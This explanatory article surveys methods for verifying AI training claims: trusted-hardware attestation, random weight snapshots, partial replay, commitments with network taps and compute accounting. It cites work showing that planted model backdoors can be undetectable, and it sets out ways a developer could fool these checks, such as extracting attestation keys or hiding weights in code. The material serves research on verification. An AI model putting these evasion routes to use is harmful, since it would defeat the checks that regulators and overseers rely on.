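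A certificate of what a model achieves provides no evidence about its training data, the amount of computation used or the model's origin. A developer who trained on pirated books could obtain one, and so could a thief who copied the weights. A regulator who limits training computation couldn't tell a model that took a week to train from one that took a year, if both reached the same loss. A memorization test might suggest that a particular passage was in the data, but it would be as uncertain as any other test of a finished model. The ethics statement in *zkLLMPoT* warns against treating a certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

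*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours cannot be found by testing the finished model, even with a much longer test.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside trusted hardware instead of proving the results cryptographically. With either method, customers still need proof that the tested weights produced their answers. Reuel and colleagues point out that this proof adds a lot of computation to every answer, which would limit its use to a few critical systems. Another open problem is ensuring that a service keeps using safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

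## Trusted hardware and outside observation of training

Cryptographic proofs and replay both check a computation. With trusted hardware, the chip signs a statement about which program it ran, and the verifier relies on that signature instead. This adds little computation, but the developer usually controls the building where the chip is kept. When the developer is a major laboratory or a state, researchers have proposed adding evidence from outside the chip, such as inspections, replay on a neutral computer and taps on the network cables.

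### How attestation works

Attestation takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurements and any values the program adds, such as the hash of a result.
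4. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurements with the hashes of software it has already inspected.

A related feature, secure boot, makes a chip refuse system software that lacks an approved signature.

Confidential computing also protects the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how several parties can send encrypted data that only an agreed program on particular hardware can open. Each party inspects the program beforehand, and the hardware signs the result. An auditor can therefore test a developer's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations this way in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

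For inference, the program can hash the weights, the input and the output, and include all three hashes in its report. A customer who knows the hash of an audited model can check it against the report for evidence that the model produced the answer, without rerunning the model or allowing for rounding differences.

For training, the program can hash the dataset, the starting weights, the settings and the final weights. Baker and colleagues call the signed result a workload certificate and note that a limited version is already available as open-source software. The certificate supports the procedure claim for the actual floating-point run, which most cryptographic proofs of training can't do.

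Trusted hardware is also much faster than cryptographic proof. In published tests on NVIDIA's H100 processor, confidential computing usually slowed language-model inference by less than 10%, whereas a cryptographic proof takes hundreds of times as long as the inference, or more. Much of the slowdown from confidential computing comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip. Large training runs move far more data between chips, so the inference figure doesn't apply to them.

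### What a signed report leaves open

Like any commitment, the hashes in a report don't show where the data came from, so an attested program can train on exactly the declared dataset even if that dataset is full of pirated books. The developer may also disguise what the program does, for example by storing extra training data where an inspector would expect settings. Baker and colleagues list finding disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem.

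A developer could also withhold an inconvenient certificate. Baker and colleagues outline a remedy in which permanent secure boot forces every chip to record every workload. The remedy covers only chips with the required software, so a machine outside the system produces no record.

The method depends on the private key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a report about a program that never ran. Shavit warned in 2023 that somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, and the owner of a data centre has that access. In 2025, researchers reported physical attacks that used fairly inexpensive equipment to extract protected secrets from widely used processors.

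Baker and colleagues found that trusted hardware in general has a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the confidential computing and related security features of its own and AMD's products. Manufacturers can fix some faults with new firmware, but they can't fix a fault in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Two rival states would also have to agree on a manufacturer that both trust.

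Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to govern models in use and finds none of them adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. Attestation therefore suits a customer who mainly worries that a cloud provider will cut corners, but it is much weaker evidence when it comes from an owner who would take the chip apart.

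### Weight snapshots and chip inspections

Shavit's proposal is meant to make physical tampering risky. Firmware on each data-centre chip would interrupt the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his example, and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the firmware stores its hash for an inspector. The timing is random because a developer who could predict it could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.

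The verifier later asks for the weights that match the hash and for a training transcript, which contains the data, settings and checkpoints that led to them. It tests the transcript with methods similar to proof of learning. Even a fragment of the model helps to identify the run, because the fragment's millions of values depend on all earlier training. An inspector also examines the chip, since most hardware attacks leave damage that is hard to hide.

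The verifier needs only a sample of the chips. Suppose the rules limit a training run to about 10^25 operations, and a developer does twice that many. Snapshots from the first half aren't incriminating, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. The second half would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 H100s, there is about a 0.3% chance that a randomly chosen one was used in the second half.

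A chip that took part has logged at least one snapshot in the past 30 days with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. One inspection thus finds evidence with probability q ≈ 0.003, and a 90% chance of detection requires

ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 770

inspections a year. If the limit were 13 times higher, 60 inspections would be enough, because exceeding it in the same way would occupy many more chips. A limit near the size of GPT-3's training run would require about 24,000. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs on the scale of 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

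The estimate assumes that the firmware works, and making it work is the harder part. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs store in different regions of memory. It also has no simple way to distinguish neural network training from climate modelling, which uses the same chips. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, and the guarantee would cover only those that the developer lets the verifier monitor. By 2023, manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

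### Partial re-execution on a neutral computer

Baker and colleagues also consider a design in which neither party has to trust the other's hardware. A separate, much smaller "trusted cluster" would rerun random segments of the declared training. The verifier would supply and operate the cluster's chips, while the developer would control the building's outside connections and make sure that little more than a pass or fail result leaves.

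The replay has to meet Choi and colleagues' two conditions, faithfulness (the checkpoints came from the declared training) and uniqueness (no other valid history fits the same weights). Rerunning a segment mainly tests faithfulness, and a skilled forger may still pass. Besides the random starting weights, random data order and memorization tests described earlier, Baker and colleagues suggest several restrictions on forgers:

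- The replay must reproduce gradients and activations as well as weights.
- It must reproduce values that a chip or a network tap securely logged during the original run.
- The verifier supplies a number partway through training, and later results must depend on it. The developer then can't have prepared those results in advance.
- The verifier accounts for the use of the developer's chips, which limits the computation available for producing a forgery.

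The developer's code needs checking too. A program could store the desired weights in its "training data" and copy them into the model, in which case an exact replay would reproduce the fraud. Baker and colleagues propose splitting the code into separate functions that have to fit the form of gradient descent:

g(t) = ∇L(W(t), B(t))

W(t+1) = W(t) + u(g(1), …, g(t))

Here u is the update rule, which the verifier might limit to 10,000 characters of code so that it can't contain a finished model. The update rule receives gradients but not the data. The verifier also recalculates the gradient with its own software. Any cheating would then have to be in the forward pass or the loss function, so the verifier can concentrate its search there.

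These restrictions would make known forgeries much harder, but researchers have tested only a few of them, and on small models. Baker and colleagues call the approach heuristic and would prefer one with a theoretical basis.

### Commitments, network taps and random challenges

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that would let the developer keep its data, weights and architecture secret even from the verifier's computer. The auditor would check zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen pieces of the run instead of replaying them. The proofs would refer to hashes that the developer published during training and to an independent record of network traffic.

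The protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to the architecture and training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Each step's hashes join a chain, so the developer can't replace an old one unnoticed.
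4. Taps on the cables between servers hash the messages that pass through them.
5. When the record is complete, the auditor signs its final hash and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
6. For each challenge, the developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the step and proves that the selected values match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared operations.

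The taps address a weakness of commitments, which is that a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. In a large run, the servers have to exchange activations and gradients at every step. If the declared run didn't produce the traffic on the cables, the proof will fail when the auditor selects a value that should have passed through them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer taps that the auditor owns and installs. In the interim, they would accept network cards inside the developer's servers that attest to their own firmware. These cards are easier to deploy, but the auditor would again have to trust hardware in the developer's possession.

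#### Proving floating-point operations

This design would prove the operations that the graphics processors actually carried out, rather than a fixed-point version of the run. It would do this by breaking each floating-point number into whole numbers that a proof system can handle.

For example, a computer stores 12 as 1.5 × 2^3 and 5 as 1.25 × 2^2. To multiply them, it multiplies 1.5 by 1.25 to get 1.875 and adds the exponents to get 5, which gives 1.875 × 2^5, or 60. The proof checks the multiplication, the addition and any rounding as separate equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes about 90 such equations.

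For most of the matrix products, the proof recalculates a random sample of 4,605 entries. Freivalds' quick check doesn't work here, because rounding can make its two sides differ even when the product is correct. If 1% of the entries in a product are false, the probability that the sample misses all of them is about 10^-20. If only one in a million is false, the sample includes a false entry less than 0.5% of the time.

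The equations must also reproduce the exact rounding and order of addition used by each type of chip. A mismatch would make an honest developer's proof fail, so each type needs its own carefully tested version of the equations.

#### What the estimates include

The estimated 2% to 10% overhead is for a run like that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It consists mostly of deterministic arithmetic, whose cost the researchers measured only in the small-scale tests described earlier. They expect the hashing to add another 0.5% to 1.5% once they have optimized it, compared with 1.6% to 3.3% for a simpler version. The proofs are extra, and these are the estimates for the main kinds of challenge:

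| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 processors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix product | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

For a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 challenges of the cheapest kind, plus 500 on single layers, 100 on chains of six layers and ten on full steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

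That is a light audit, because if 1% of the steps were false, ten full-step challenges would include a false one only about 10% of the time, and a cheaper challenge may check an operation that the developer did correctly. The formal analysis assumes 1,000 sampled steps, which would have about a 0.004% chance of missing every false step. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget, on top of the overhead during training. Even then, the auditor would have only a 1% chance of selecting any particular false step.

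Checking a limit on computation is easier. The developer declares the limit in advance, and every proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + operations in step t

F(t) must stay at or below the limit. A developer who trains a wider model than it declared can't correctly open the commitment to the weights. Extra training steps add messages that can be counted using the taps. If the developer secretly doubles the amount of data, about half the batches contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Its reliability depends on the extra data being spread over the run and all the training taking place on the monitored machines.

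They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. Neither this timetable nor the total overhead comes from a working system.

#### What the design excludes

The design applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and only to pretraining. It doesn't yet cover the following:

- Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as leading examples.
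- Reinforcement learning after pretraining.
- Runs spread over several data centres.
- Messages between processors inside one server, which the taps can't see.

These are large gaps, since mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are both common at the frontier. The design also doesn't yet prove that the starting weights are untrained, so the running total would leave out any computation already used to train them.

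Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is the proof of the backward pass, which nobody has demonstrated for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic of the original run. They aim to try it first on a model with at least a million weights, and say that failure could force them to redesign the protocol.

A more practical problem is working out which bytes on a cable correspond to which numbers in the model. The mapping depends on the settings of NVIDIA's communication software, which has no stable public format. The taps also need to hash at least 400 gigabits per second.

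Storing only the last 100 sets of weights is feasible, but the auditor's random challenge may select a step from months earlier. The developer would have to keep every set of weights, or save enough checkpoints to reproduce any step exactly. Auditing the run in shorter windows would avoid this, but the published security analysis doesn't cover that version.

### Runs that nobody declares

Even if all these problems were solved, a developer who proved every step of a permitted run could still have trained a forbidden model on other machines. The certificate would be true, because its commitments, proofs and network records cover only the declared run. The verifier also needs evidence about what the developer's other chips were doing, and about whether the developer has chips that nobody else knows about.

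For known data centres, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips did in total, then subtracts the declared work that it has been able to check. Even a small remainder can matter. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and accounts for 95% of their time over 90 days, 450,000 chip-days are left. At about 10^15 operations per second, that is enough for

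450,000 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25

operations, or nearly four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. At 40% of full speed, the remainder would still exceed the threshold.

The total amount of computation is hard to measure from outside. Power meters show how much electricity the chips use, but the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software. A developer can also inflate its declared work to hide something else, for example by claiming it ran the same job several times or by adding useless instructions to its code. The verifier therefore has to check how much computation the declared jobs really took, as well as whether their results are correct.

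Another option is to make undeclared training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast internal links but an outside connection just fast enough for text. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they couldn't efficiently exchange gradients with other groups. This doesn't require access to the developer's code, but someone has to inspect the cables and keep monitoring them.

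To find hidden data centres, Shavit, like Scher and Thiergart, would track chips from the few factories that make them instead of looking for suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so a violator may not need one conspicuous data centre, and monitoring may have to extend to fairly small ones. Chips that left the factory before tracking began would still have to be found.

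Baker and colleagues recommend also gathering evidence from people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, alongside the technical methods. These could start sooner because they don't depend on new hardware, and they might reveal a secret project that no network tap could detect. Their success would depend on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

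### Training certificates in law and practice

As of October 2026, no law or technical standard appears to require the kind of training certificate described here, and no major AI laboratory appears to issue one for its models. The UK pilot with Anthropic covered evaluations of a model, not its training history.

The closest legal rules are thresholds for training computation. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which gives its developer additional duties. A US executive order, revoked in 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the EU threshold relies on developers' own reports of their computation, as the US rule did. Ansari describes the UK's code of practice for frontier AI as still emerging and not legally binding.
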